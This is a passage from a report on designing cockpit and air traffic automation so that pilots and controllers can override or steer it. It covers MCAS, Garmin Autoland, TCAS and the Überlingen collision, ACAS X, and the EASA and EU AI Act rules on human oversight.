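Tailoring the cues to each pilot is riskier. Duchevet and colleagues suggest adapting FOCUS to how each pilot scans the instruments, which could reduce unnecessary boxes. But if a pilot habitually neglects vertical speed, a tool adapted to that habit might stop flagging the omission.

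Another system, the Cognitive Shadow, learned how three experienced pilots decided whether to continue an unstable approach. According to Causse and colleagues, models of the individual pilots predicted about 89% of the decisions, while a model of the group predicted all of them. Three pilots are too few to prove much, but the result gives no reason to expect individual models to be better.

Other people may still be able to change settings that are locked for the pilot. Kirwan (2023), in *The Future Impact of Digital Assistants on Aviation Safety Culture*, warns that an AI's owners could raise or lower the priority of safety relative to aims such as efficiency. In a tool for the first seconds of an emergency, neither the pilot nor the airline should be able to change that priority.

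### What if the tool has the wrong diagnosis?

The main objection to locking the settings is that the tool may misdiagnose the emergency. FOCUS depends on aircraft data, and a faulty sensor or the wrong procedure could lead it to highlight the wrong instrument. A pilot who spots the error cannot correct the diagnosis.

Kirwan lists the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents among the emergencies in which an assistant connected to all the sensors might diagnose in seconds what takes a crew minutes. But software acting on a false sensor reading contributed to both accidents.

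The Boeing 737 MAX had a system called MCAS, which was conventional software, not AI. It pushed the nose down when the wing seemed to be meeting the air at too steep an angle, using a reading from only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, that sensor gave a falsely high reading soon after take-off. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

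Pilots could counter each push with switches on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they let go. To stop it completely, they had to cut power to the motor with two other switches. The crew of Flight 610 never did so, and Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals. The Ethiopian crew cut the power, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the manual trim wheel. They turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

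Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted push within about four seconds. That leaves very little time to recover from being startled, especially with other warnings going off at once.

Adjustable settings would probably not have saved either flight. The crews had no time to work out a better threshold for a system they barely knew. They needed a quick way to stop it permanently, and controls that still worked afterwards. Boeing's redesign changed how MCAS behaves without giving pilots a new setting. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading, and never pushes harder than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the column.

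FOCUS is less dangerous than MCAS because it does not move the controls. A wrong cue distracts the pilot, who can still fly the aircraft normally. But bad advice can also lead the pilot to make a bad control input. If an assistant had relied on the faulty sensor on Flight 610, it might have warned the crew of an imminent stall, and the standard response to that is to lower the nose.

### An off switch that works under stress

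The best reply to the objection is to keep the settings locked but let the pilot switch the tool off and check its output against independent instruments. The MCAS accidents show that both the off switch and the instrument check need careful design.

FOCUS's off switch is poorly placed because Duchevet and colleagues put the controls on the same tablet that pilots ignored during the emergency. In the first trial, pilots noticed when FOCUS stayed on too long and could turn it off by hand, but a startled pilot should not have to search a screen for the control. A button on the control column or sidestick would be much easier to find.

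After a pilot cancels FOCUS, it should also stay off for the rest of that event unless the pilot asks for it again. The pilot may still have a racing heart and sweaty hands, so an automatic detector could otherwise restart it moments later, much as MCAS returned after each correction.

Providing independent instruments is harder than it sounds. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* asks whether there are enough displays free of AI filtering for people to check the system's true state. FOCUS meets part of this requirement because its boxes surround the ordinary readings without replacing them. But if FOCUS and the display take their speed from the same faulty sensor, they will agree and both be wrong. The pilot needs a second, independent source, and the tool should show when the two sources disagree instead of choosing one without telling the pilot.

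Pilots also need practice doubting the tool. Duchevet and colleagues warn that it seems dangerous to build strong trust in training and then rely only on the assistant when things go wrong. Simulator sessions should therefore include some false cues, so pilots learn what a wrong box looks like and practise switching it off.

### Emergency autoland and the flight to Colorado

Emergency autoland goes much further than FOCUS. Garmin's version, for smaller aircraft, chooses an airport, radios controllers, flies the approach, lands and stops. A passenger can start it with a button if the pilot collapses, or it can start automatically. A pilot who is able to fly can cancel it with the autopilot disconnect button, but a crew that prefers another airport has to cancel it and take over.

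The first confirmed use of Garmin Autoland in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* identifies the aircraft as a Beechcraft King Air B200 built in 1984 and fitted with the system in February 2025. Two pilots were repositioning it from Aspen, Colorado, with no passengers.

Shortly after take-off, the cabin lost pressure. Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reports that, according to the operator's chief executive, Autoland activated by itself once the pressure had fallen to an unsafe level. The pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system engaged, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. The aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

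ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration confirmed that the pilot had lost contact with controllers and that an emergency autoland system was in use. The account of the pilots' decision comes from the operator.

The pilots could have cancelled the landing, but they judged that the automation was the better choice. That decision was an important use of their authority. Lack of oxygen can impair judgement without the person noticing, so it also made sense for the system to keep flying unless someone deliberately stopped it. If it had required approval every few minutes, it could have failed when the pilot was unconscious, which is the emergency it was designed for.

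The system misdescribed the emergency. Its automated radio calls reported "pilot incapacitation", according to Particle News' *Garmin Autoland Executes First Real‑World Emergency Landing on King Air in Colorado*, but the operator said neither pilot was incapacitated. The mistake was a safe one, because controllers who believe nobody is flying will keep other aircraft away. In another emergency, though, they might need to know that a pilot is awake and able to help. A button that let pilots change the message to "pilots conscious, autoland continuing" would correct an input without affecting the choice of airport or the landing.

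One successful landing cannot show how often the system would choose badly or whether a crew would notice in time. Thurber (2025) reports in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* that the aircraft flew on to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet, low enough for a crew to fly without a pressurized cabin.

### When seconds turn into minutes

The same emergency can call for different controls as it develops. The King Air's pilots needed their oxygen masks at once, but the flight then lasted long enough for them to consider whether the automation was doing the right thing. An airliner struck by lightning may have failed systems and need a new airport, but by then the crew may have time to set priorities for the diversion.

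A designer could divide the controls as follows.

| Situation | What the pilot can do to the tool |
|---|---|
| The aircraft is not yet under control | Ignore it or switch it off with one action |
| The aircraft is steady but the cause is unclear | Also ask for an explanation and correct a wrong diagnosis |
| The aircraft is steady and the cause is known | Also change goal priorities, within fixed safety limits |

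Explanations are likely to become useful once the aircraft is steady. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* suggests that pilots might find them more useful in less clear-cut events, such as an electronics failure or an automation malfunction. The tool is also most likely to misdiagnose these events, so a pilot who reads the explanation should be able to correct the diagnosis.

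A timer would be a poor way to unlock these settings, because an emergency can outlast it. In 2009, Air France Flight 447 fell from about 38,000 feet into the Atlantic in roughly three and a half minutes, and its crew never recovered from the stall. A 30-second timer would have unlocked the settings while the aircraft was still falling.

A better rule would require both a steady aircraft and a deliberate action by the pilot. The software could check that the speed, bank and rate of descent had stayed within normal limits for, say, 15 seconds, and then make the extra controls available for the pilot to open. If the aircraft became unsteady again, the settings would lock at their tested values, but the off switch would always work. Because a faulty sensor could make a steady aircraft look unsteady, the pilot should also be able to correct a wrong diagnosis after switching the tool off.

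## Fixing whom the pilot obeys when a collision warning and a controller disagree

FOCUS is still a prototype, but since 1990 airliners have carried an emergency tool whose aims pilots cannot change. When two aircraft get dangerously close, the airborne collision avoidance system issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. Pilots have less freedom to ignore this system than FOCUS users have to ignore theirs, because international rules require pilots to follow the advisory even if a controller has just told them to do the opposite. Those rules became clear only after a collision in which one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed the advisory.

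### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

At least 25,000 aircraft carry TCAS II, the most common version of the system, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation. TCAS II detects other aircraft from their transponder signals, which report their height. It does not take account of controllers' clearances or pilots' intentions. This independence matters because the system is a last resort for when a controller or crew has made a mistake.

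An encounter between two equipped aircraft can unfold as follows.

1. A traffic advisory, typically 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach, prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft. They must not manoeuvre because of it.

2. If the danger remains, a resolution advisory follows, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. To choose it, the software compares a climb with a descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react. It normally takes the direction that leaves more vertical distance, and the mildest manoeuvre that leaves enough (300 to 700 feet, depending on height).

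3. The first aircraft to choose a direction transmits a restriction to the other, such as "do not pass above". The second aircraft's software then chooses the opposite direction.

4. If both choose the same direction at once, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its advisory.

5. The software reassesses every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse the advisory.

In most encounters only one aircraft receives a resolution advisory. When both do, each crew's safety depends on how the other responds. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, 25 seconds from their closest approach, and the advisories call for one to climb and the other to descend. A crew that responds starts to climb or descend after five seconds, at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. Ignoring the time needed to reach that rate, each responding aircraft moves 500 feet by the closest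 approach.

| What the crews do | Vertical distance at the closest approach |
|---|---|
| Both follow their advisories | 1,000 feet |
| One follows, the other stays level | 500 feet |
| One follows, the other moves in the same direction | 0 feet |

A crew in the last row may have had a sensible reason for its choice, since either direction could have worked at the start. The choice fails because the other aircraft is already moving in the same direction. EUROCONTROL warns that when a crew ignores a coordinated advisory, the other aircraft's system can be less effective than if the crew's own aircraft had no system.

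### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Two aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet at night near the German town of Überlingen, both controlled from Zurich. A Tupolev Tu-154 was taking 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 with two pilots was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. In *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute from the flight recorders.

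| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic |
| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev's advisory is to climb and the Boeing's is to descend; the Tupolev crew begins to descend |
| 21:34:58 | The Boeing crew disconnects the autopilot and begins to descend |
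| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the Tupolev crew acknowledges it |
| 21:35:10 | The Boeing's advisory strengthens to a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew reports its descent to the controller |
| 21:35:24 | The Tupolev's advisory strengthens to a faster climb |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board died. The Tupolev crew had noticed that the two instructions conflicted. Three seconds after the advisory, a copilot with no official duty on the flight pointed out that it called for a climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot at the controls then pulled back, which stopped the descent from steepening, but a second later the controller repeated the instruction to descend. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was on their right, although it was approaching from the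 left.

The BFU identified two immediate causes. The controller noticed too late that the aircraft would pass too close to each other, and the Tupolev crew kept descending against its TCAS advisory. Failures by several organisations also contributed. The Swiss air navigation company had for years tolerated a night-time arrangement in which one controller worked while the other rested. The rules on collision avoidance were incomplete and partly contradictory. For example, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, the TCAS pilot's guide called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a crew could reasonably take to mean that the controller's instructions took priority.

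A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision over Japan in January 2001. A Boeing 747 crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of their collision warning system's advisory to climb, while a DC-10 crew followed their own system's advisory to descend. Both crews swerved at the last moment. The two aircraft were carrying 677 people, and the 747's manoeuvre injured 100 people on board.

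Japan published its report on that incident eleven days after Überlingen and asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, to settle which instruction takes priority. BFU made the same request. According to MiGFlug, ICAO amended its rules in November 2003 to give the advisory priority over the controller's instruction.

The BFU investigators reasoned that a crew that consults the controller or checks other instruments after an advisory may use up the time it needs to avoid the other aircraft. They concluded that the system makes sense only if crews everywhere follow its advisories. The Boeing crew had followed theirs, and FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* describes them as the only party the investigators did not fault.

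Engineers also had to change the software, because the version on both aircraft could not reverse an advisory if the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically while both descended or both climbed. Version 7.1 checks whether its own aircraft is following its advisory. If one crew is going the wrong way, the software can reverse the other crew's advisory, provided that at least ten seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least four remain. ICAO has required all systems to make this check since January 2017.

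### What the pilot must do and the controller must stop doing

Current ICAO procedures require a pilot who receives a resolution advisory to follow it immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. The pilot must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory, must deviate no further than it requires, and must follow any change to it. The pilot must tell the controller about any deviation from a clearance as soon as workload allows, and return to the clearance promptly once the conflict is over. EU law contains almost identical wording.

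The main exception is that pilots need not follow an advisory if doing so would endanger their own aircraft. Stall, windshear and ground proximity warnings also take precedence over the advisory. The rule still applies when pilots can see another aircraft, because that aircraft may not be the one that triggered the advisory, and it may be about to follow an advisory of its own.

The captain still has final authority. ICAO (2022) reminded governments in a letter that nothing in the rules of the air relieves the captain of responsibility for taking whatever action will best avert a collision. The procedures also preserve the captain's "best judgement and full authority". This authority is compatible with the duty to follow the advisory if the captain uses it for dangers the system cannot assess, such as an imminent stall, and not to override the direction it advises.

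When warnings have a fixed order of priority, a false alarm can block a genuine one. EUROCONTROL notes that false satellite navigation signals can set off a ground proximity warning even at cruising altitude. TCAS II then gives no resolution advisories until ten seconds after that warning ends.

Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". The correct reply is "roger", although the controller may pass on traffic information if the crew asks for it. The controller is no longer responsible for separating the aircraft from others affected by its manoeuvre. That responsibility returns when the controller acknowledges that the crew has resumed its clearance, or when the crew accepts a new one.

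The controller's responsibility for separation ends as soon as an aircraft leaves its clearance to follow an advisory, which can happen before the controller knows about it. The ban on new instructions starts only when the pilot reports. At Überlingen the first report came 23 seconds after the advisories and 13 seconds before the collision, so today's ban would not have stopped the controller from repeating the instruction at 21:35:03. Until a pilot reports, the only safeguard is the pilots' duty to disregard such instructions. Some countries now send advisories directly to controllers' screens, but ICAO has no procedures for using that information.

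Pilots can also switch the system to a mode that gives only traffic advisories, which the rules allow in limited circumstances, such as some in-flight failures. According to ICAO's manual, a crew that does not intend to follow resolution advisories is safer using this mode than leaving them on and ignoring them. The other aircraft's software can then detect that this aircraft will not coordinate, and can advise either a climb or a descent.

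### A warning table with fixed costs

TCAS II applies hand-written rules, while its planned replacement, ACAS X, chooses advisories from a table that engineers compute in advance. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) explain in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that choosing advisories is hard because sensors are noisy and both pilots and aircraft vary in how they respond. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) add in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* that TCAS II's logic is difficult to modify.

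The engineers model each encounter as a series of decisions with uncertain results, known as a Markov decision process. In its standard form, the expected cost of action *a* in situation *s* is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × min *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *c* is the immediate cost, such as the penalty for an alert, and *P* is the probability that the action leads to situation *s*′ at the next step. The last term is the cost of the best action available from *s*′. A method called dynamic programming fills in the table by working backwards from the closest approach, where the outcome is known. In flight, the software estimates the positions and speeds of both aircraft about once a second and looks up the cost of each advisory. It then adds costs for current conditions, such as being close to the ground, and picks the action with the lowest total cost, which may be to do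 nothing.

An invented example shows what happens when the penalty for needless alerts increases. One aircraft is descending towards another that is flying level. There is an 80% chance that the descending aircraft will level off safely and a 20% chance that it will keep descending. The software can issue an advisory 30 seconds before the closest approach or wait until 20 seconds before, when it will be clear whether the aircraft is levelling off. If it keeps descending, the chance of a collision is 1% with the early advisory and 5% with the late one. The penalty is 1,000 points for a collision and *n* points for a needless alert.

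cost of alerting at 30 seconds = 0.8 × *n* + 0.2 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.8*n* + 2

cost of waiting = 0.2 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 10

When *n* is 5, alerting early loses 6 points, so the software issues the advisory at 30 seconds. Raising *n* to 15 increases that loss to 14 points, so the software waits. This spares crews many needless alerts but raises the overall chance of a collision from 0.2% to 1%.

A diversion assistant can safely let a crew change its weights if a separate filter removes the unsafe airports first. ACAS X has no such filter, because its costs determine how much collision risk the software accepts before it alerts. Changing them would also affect the people in the other aircraft, who have no say in it.

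Pilots would also have little basis for choosing a better value. Data from several airlines show about one resolution advisory for every 3,000 short- and medium-haul flights, and EUROCONTROL says a crew cannot judge during the event whether an advisory is needed. A pilot who had received two advisories that seemed needless might raise the penalty on alerts, which delays them, without ever meeting the rare case in which the delay mattered. Controllers have reason to want fewer advisories because advisories disrupt traffic, but a system meant to catch controllers' mistakes should not depend on a setting that controllers can change.

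Engineers can adjust the costs during design, test the result on millions of simulated encounters and give every aircraft the same table. They measure the benefit with a risk ratio:

risk ratio = risk of collision with the system ÷ risk of collision without it

In the European validation study, TCAS II's logic had a ratio of 4.9%, cutting the modelled risk about twentyfold. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, achieved between 3.7% and 4.2%, and it reduced the number of resolution advisories in 12 million simulated flight hours from 1,624 to 638. But TCAS II was slightly more effective when both aircraft had a system and were between 5,000 and 13,500 feet.

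The EU approved ACAS Xa for use in March 2025. A month later, EUROCONTROL could not say when the first equipped aircraft would fly in Europe, because some components still needed approval. In the United States, the FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) gives guidance on operating both generations of the system. AVweb's *FAA Advisory Circular Opens The Door For TCAS Upgrade* reports that ACAS X is not mandatory there and should come into use over the next few years.

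### When a crew can adapt the alerts

ACAS Xo, an optional extension with two modes, lets pilots change how the system treats one particular aircraft. It is meant for planned close encounters, such as approaches to parallel runways, where normal alerts would often be unnecessary.

| Mode | Effect on the designated aircraft | Built-in limits |
|---|---|---|
| Designated No Alerts | Suppresses all advisories about it | Suspended if the aircraft is part of a conflict with several others; ends once the two aircraft are moving apart and more than 6 nautical miles apart sideways |
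| Closely Spaced Parallel Operations 3000 | Applies modified alerting, with all the usual advisories still available | For runways at least 3,000 feet apart; pilots cannot designate an aircraft when above about 14,000 feet |

In both modes, the crew can designate only one aircraft at a time and keeps normal protection against all the others. Pilots choose before any emergency begins, between behaviours that engineers have already defined, and cannot enter a cost of their own. The main remaining danger is designating the wrong aircraft, especially in the first mode, which would then give no warning about that aircraft.

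The EU approved ACAS Xo together with ACAS Xa, but in April 2025 Europe had no approved operating procedures for either mode, and it was unclear when manufacturers would supply the equipment. Europe therefore has no operational record of whether crews would use the modes well.

### How often pilots follow the advisory

More than a decade after ICAO settled the order of precedence, many crews still did not fly advisories correctly. EUROCONTROL analysed a year of radar recordings from the late 2010s, covering about 9 million flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022). The recordings contained 1,242 initial advisories. Among those that required a manoeuvre and lasted long enough to assess, the pilots' response was correct in 55% of cases after 8 seconds and 54% after 12 seconds.

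The other 45% included crews who moved in the right direction but too weakly, crews who moved too far, and crews who did nothing or went the opposite way. A weak response is much less dangerous than an opposite one, so a single compliance rate gives only a rough idea of the risk.

*Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* did not look into why pilots failed to comply. According to EUROCONTROL, pilots ignore advisories or do the opposite mainly because they misread the display or mishear the instruction, give the controller priority, or make their own manoeuvre after seeing the other aircraft.

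Needless alerts probably contribute too. Most advisories occur within 2,000 feet of the height at which an aircraft will level off, and pilots often regard these as a nuisance. The software projects the current climb or descent forward without accounting for the plan to level off. Crews can prevent many of these advisories by slowing their climb or descent near the assigned height.

Better wording solved one part of the problem. An older advisory, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", meant that pilots should reduce their rate of climb or descent, but some increased it. A review of French airspace found 15 such responses in 2004 and 2005. Version 7.1 replaced the advisory with "Level off, level off", which names the manoeuvre.

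Airbus has gone further by letting the autopilot fly the advisory while the pilot monitors it and can still take over by hand. The function is standard on the A350 and A380, and in September 2021 about a third of A320-family aircraft and A330s were using it. ACAS X addresses the same problem by coping better when a pilot does not comply. In the European validation study, its safety advantage over TCAS II was about 47% when one pilot ignored the advisory, much larger than when everyone complied.

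### What a learned assistant can borrow

Überlingen shows why someone has to decide which instruction takes precedence before two instructions conflict. ISA already has a clear order, because no aircraft moves until the controller clears it. A future cockpit assistant that called for a go-around while the tower was clearing the aircraft to land would also need a clear order of precedence. The rule would have to cover both the pilot and the controller, and include a short standard phrase to tell the controller that the crew is following the assistant.

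Designers should also expect people to break the rule. If an assistant's output affects other aircraft, its software should check whether its user is following the advice, as version 7.1 does, and stop assuming compliance when the evidence suggests otherwise.

The duty to obey is much harder to transfer to COMBI and FOCUS. Pilots have to obey TCAS II because another crew may be relying on a matching manoeuvre, and a pilot who doesn't follow its instruction can make both aircraft less safe. A crew that rejects the airport COMBI recommends does not disrupt a plan coordinated with another crew. FOCUS directs one pilot's attention and coordinates with nobody else. Users of both tools can therefore use their own judgement without the danger that made a strict rule necessary for collision avoidance.

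The task is also unusually narrow. TCAS II and ACAS Xa give only vertical instructions, and engineers can simulate huge numbers of possible encounters. MGHPCC's *ACAS X* describes the newer family as using machine learning, but the family's table does not change in flight, and ACAS Xa always gives the same output for the same inputs. It would be far harder to simulate every way a diversion might become complicated or every cause of a startled pilot's confusion.

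Although TCAS II is well tested, in rare cases it has treated its own aircraft's transponder signal as an intruder and issued a false advisory. Pilots are expected to follow even false advisories because they cannot identify them in time. This rule is defensible because decades of monitoring and the modelled risk ratio indicate that following advisories prevents far more collisions than it causes. Anyone proposing a similar duty to follow a learned assistant would need a comparable estimate that includes the accidents the tool might cause.

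## Checking the design against aviation and AI rules

ICAO rules and EU law require pilots to follow a resolution advisory. No comparable rule covers how a crew should treat advice from COMBI, how a controller should treat advice from ISA, or how a startled pilot should treat FOCUS. The European guidance and law on AI cover override at length but contain very little about steering, which means changing what the tool aims for. A developer could meet their main requirements for human oversight with a tool whose users cannot change any of its goals.

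### What EASA asks of a Level 2 tool

EASA's March 2024 concept paper sets objectives for the applicant, the company seeking approval. The applicant identifies each user's goals, describes which tasks the person and the tool will perform, and documents how users' views shaped the design. Pilots and controllers can influence the tool's aims during design, but the paper gives them no right to change those aims later.

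EASA's Level 2 requires that users be able to override the tool. At Level 2A, they also need feedback early enough to double-check or veto its decisions and actions. EASA bases the time allowed on the amount of information and how critical the action is, so a veto period long enough for one line of text may be too short for a longer message.

EASA adds objectives for tools at Level 2B. Such a tool should detect when the user's plan is suboptimal, propose a better one, and be able to "process and act upon a proposal rejection". In abnormal situations, it should also act on the user's arguments. It should accept changes in who does what, so a pilot could tell it to handle the radio for the rest of the flight.

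The objective on arguments comes closest to steering. Suppose a controller tells a Level 2B sequencing tool that the taxiway is full. The tool could drop one proposal, or it could favour departures in every later calculation. EASA does not specify which, but it defines collaboration as joint work towards a common goal, which suggests that the controller and the tool negotiate how to reach the goal without changing it.

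Users should also be able to have the tool's picture of the situation changed on request, for example so that a pilot can correct a wrong diagnosis. This changes an input but not the tool's priorities.

EASA suggests that an explanation could include the tool's underlying goal, the weight given to each factor, and any trade-off between operational needs, cost and risk. If the tool allows customisation, users should be able to choose how detailed its explanations are. A pilot might therefore learn that the tool is weighted towards cost and ask for more detail, but be unable to change the weighting.

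Airlines may get more control than pilots. The paper mentions letting "operators" tailor a tool to their operational needs, and elsewhere calls them "operators/airlines". It adds that pilots could receive information about their airline's customisation before they fly. None of the objectives on explanation, teaming or task allocation requires goals that the pilot or controller can change.

### What is binding so far

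The concept paper is guidance, but it can affect individual projects. EASA has applied its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular design.

EASA is preparing general rules on AI trustworthiness and proposed detailed specifications, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, they cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had still not responded to them.

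A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that EASA planned it for 2026. EASA intends to amend several regulations, including those on aircrew, controller licensing and air traffic services. The proposed third issue of the concept paper, published in June 2026, adds guidance but does not make these proposals law.

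Developers already have to satisfy ordinary aviation rules, whether or not a tool uses AI. For large aeroplanes, the certification specification CS 25.1302 requires flight-deck equipment to behave predictably and let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. Crews must also be able to reach and use the controls as quickly as the task demands. The United States has an almost identical rule. Both rules support letting the crew override a tool, but they don't require that its goals be adjustable.

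Initially, EASA also will not accept machine learning in software that needs either of the two highest assurance levels for airborne systems, which apply where an error could have the most serious effects. This is another reason to put COMBI's minimum-fuel check in ordinary code, outside any trained model.

### Article 14 and its route into aviation

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing the system must be able to:

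- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of the temptation to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

A tool with locked goals can satisfy all five. The fifth needs interpretation in aviation because an automatic landing system cannot simply halt on final approach. Stopping it safely means returning control to someone who can fly the aircraft.

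Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to high-risk systems in products regulated under the aviation laws it lists. Instead, Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation law, the Basic Regulation, to require the European Commission to take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, when it adopts certain aviation rules on AI safety components. EASA's 2025 proposal is part of that work. The phrase "take account of" leaves regulators some room to adapt a requirement such as the stop function to flight.

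The EU's deadlines for high-risk AI systems changed in 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that an amending regulation appeared on 24 July and would enter into force three days later. Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light* lists the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products under EU safety legislation. Neither date makes EASA's proposed specifications binding. The July regulation also amended the Basic Regulation, so a developer should work from the consolidated text, not from Article 108 as it stood in 2024.

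The AI Act's rules on emotion recognition may also apply to FOCUS, because it infers a pilot's state from bodily data such as heart rate. The Act bans systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and lists other emotion recognition among its high-risk uses. Surprise, unlike startle, is an emotion, so a tool that detects both could count as emotion recognition. Its safety purpose should exempt it from the ban, but an airline could not rely on that exception if it used the same heart-rate data to decide which pilots to promote.

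### Does the Act rule out language models?

The AI Act does not ban large language models from safety-critical systems, although Kirwan writes in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* that it currently rules them out because they can invent information. Article 5 prohibits particular practices, such as social scoring, but not language models as a technology. Other articles set duties for companies that supply general-purpose models. A high-risk system that contains a general-purpose model must still meet the requirements on accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

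EASA's documents do not forbid these models either. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists them among the technologies for which the agency needs guidance. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of the proposed third issue, the proposal would cautiously allow ready-made models, with strict limits on how critical their function can be and careful evaluation of their performance.

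The main obstacle is that a developer would have to show that the model performs reliably enough for its task, which is hard when slightly different wording can produce a different answer. For that reason, Kirwan may well be right that early assistants will use narrower models.

A language model might still have a limited role in a tool like COMBI. If a pilot said "get these passengers home tonight", the model could turn that into a proposed ranking of the three aims. The crew would confirm the ranking before the software used it, and the fixed fuel check would still apply, so a misunderstanding could not loosen a safety limit.

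### The American position

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* requires that AI be shown to be safe before anyone uses it in aviation. The FAA's slides on the roadmap (2024) list its principles, including working in small steps, using existing regulations as far as possible, and treating AI as an engineering tool, not as a being. Airways links the last of these to keeping accountability clear.

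According to the slides, the FAA has authority only over safety. It would therefore have reason to ask whether COMBI's ranking could reduce fuel margins, but no obvious reason to decide whether comfort should come before profit, which would remain a choice for airlines and crews.

Later American documents still do not provide the missing detailed rules. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning acknowledges that traditional design assurance is not enough for such systems. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which reports research from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify them. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) issued an AI policy in August, but it covers the department's own staff and does not set requirements for cockpit tools.

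### When a changed setting becomes a changed design

EASA's 2024 guidance covers only models that are frozen when the authority approves them. The FAA likewise distinguishes learned AI, which gives fixed results, from learning AI, which can keep changing in operation. If COMBI's developers retrained it on another year of pilots' choices, they would have a different model from the approved one and would need new evidence for it, even if the screen looked the same.

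The approval route depends on where the tool is. For tools in aircraft, EU and US rules class design changes as minor or major by their effect on airworthiness. An approved design organisation can approve many minor changes itself, while major ones generally go to the authority. Lowering COMBI's fuel limit could admit airports that the original tests excluded, so a developer should expect to justify it as a design change. Even if the change were approved, the tool could not permit less fuel than the operating rules require.

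For air traffic control, EU law covers the whole working system, including people, procedures and equipment. EASA explains that the air traffic provider manages a change, assesses its safety, and obtains approval for all of it. The regulation lets the authority decide which notified changes to review in detail. Adding a departures-first button to ISA would therefore involve the training and the handover briefing as well as the software.

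Changing a value within an approved range, as when a pilot enters a new cost index, does not alter the aircraft's approved design. Under DO-178C, aviation's main software standard, an airline can also modify some software without a new review, as long as the changes stay within constraints set during certification and cannot affect the protected parts.

ISA's developers could likewise test both settings of the tie-break between equally good sequences and seek approval for both, even if the first towers to use ISA kept the setting locked. A tower that later wanted to favour departures would then already have much of the evidence it needed, though it would still have to assess the change in its own procedures.

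### Who answers for an accident

When a pilot or controller follows bad advice or refuses good advice, who is liable depends partly on the kind of legal case. After an accident on an international flight, passengers or their families usually claim against the airline. Under the Montreal Convention, the airline cannot use lack of fault as a defense against proven damages of up to 151,880 special drawing rights (roughly $200,000) per passenger. It can contest damages above that limit by proving that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely responsible.

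The developer may also have to pay compensation. A revised EU directive on product liability expressly treats software as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If COMBI recommended a closed runway because of a defect, an injured passenger could have a claim against the developer. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

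Individuals can be prosecuted over an accident, including people who were not at the controls. In 2007, after the controller in the Überlingen collision had died, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air navigation company of negligent homicide. The trial also examined the company's staffing and management.

The EU's "just culture" rules on reporting incidents protect pilots and controllers from punishment by their employers for decisions that match their training and experience, with exceptions such as gross negligence. The rules do not prevent criminal prosecution. Clear training on when to refuse a tool would make it easier to show that a decision was reasonable.

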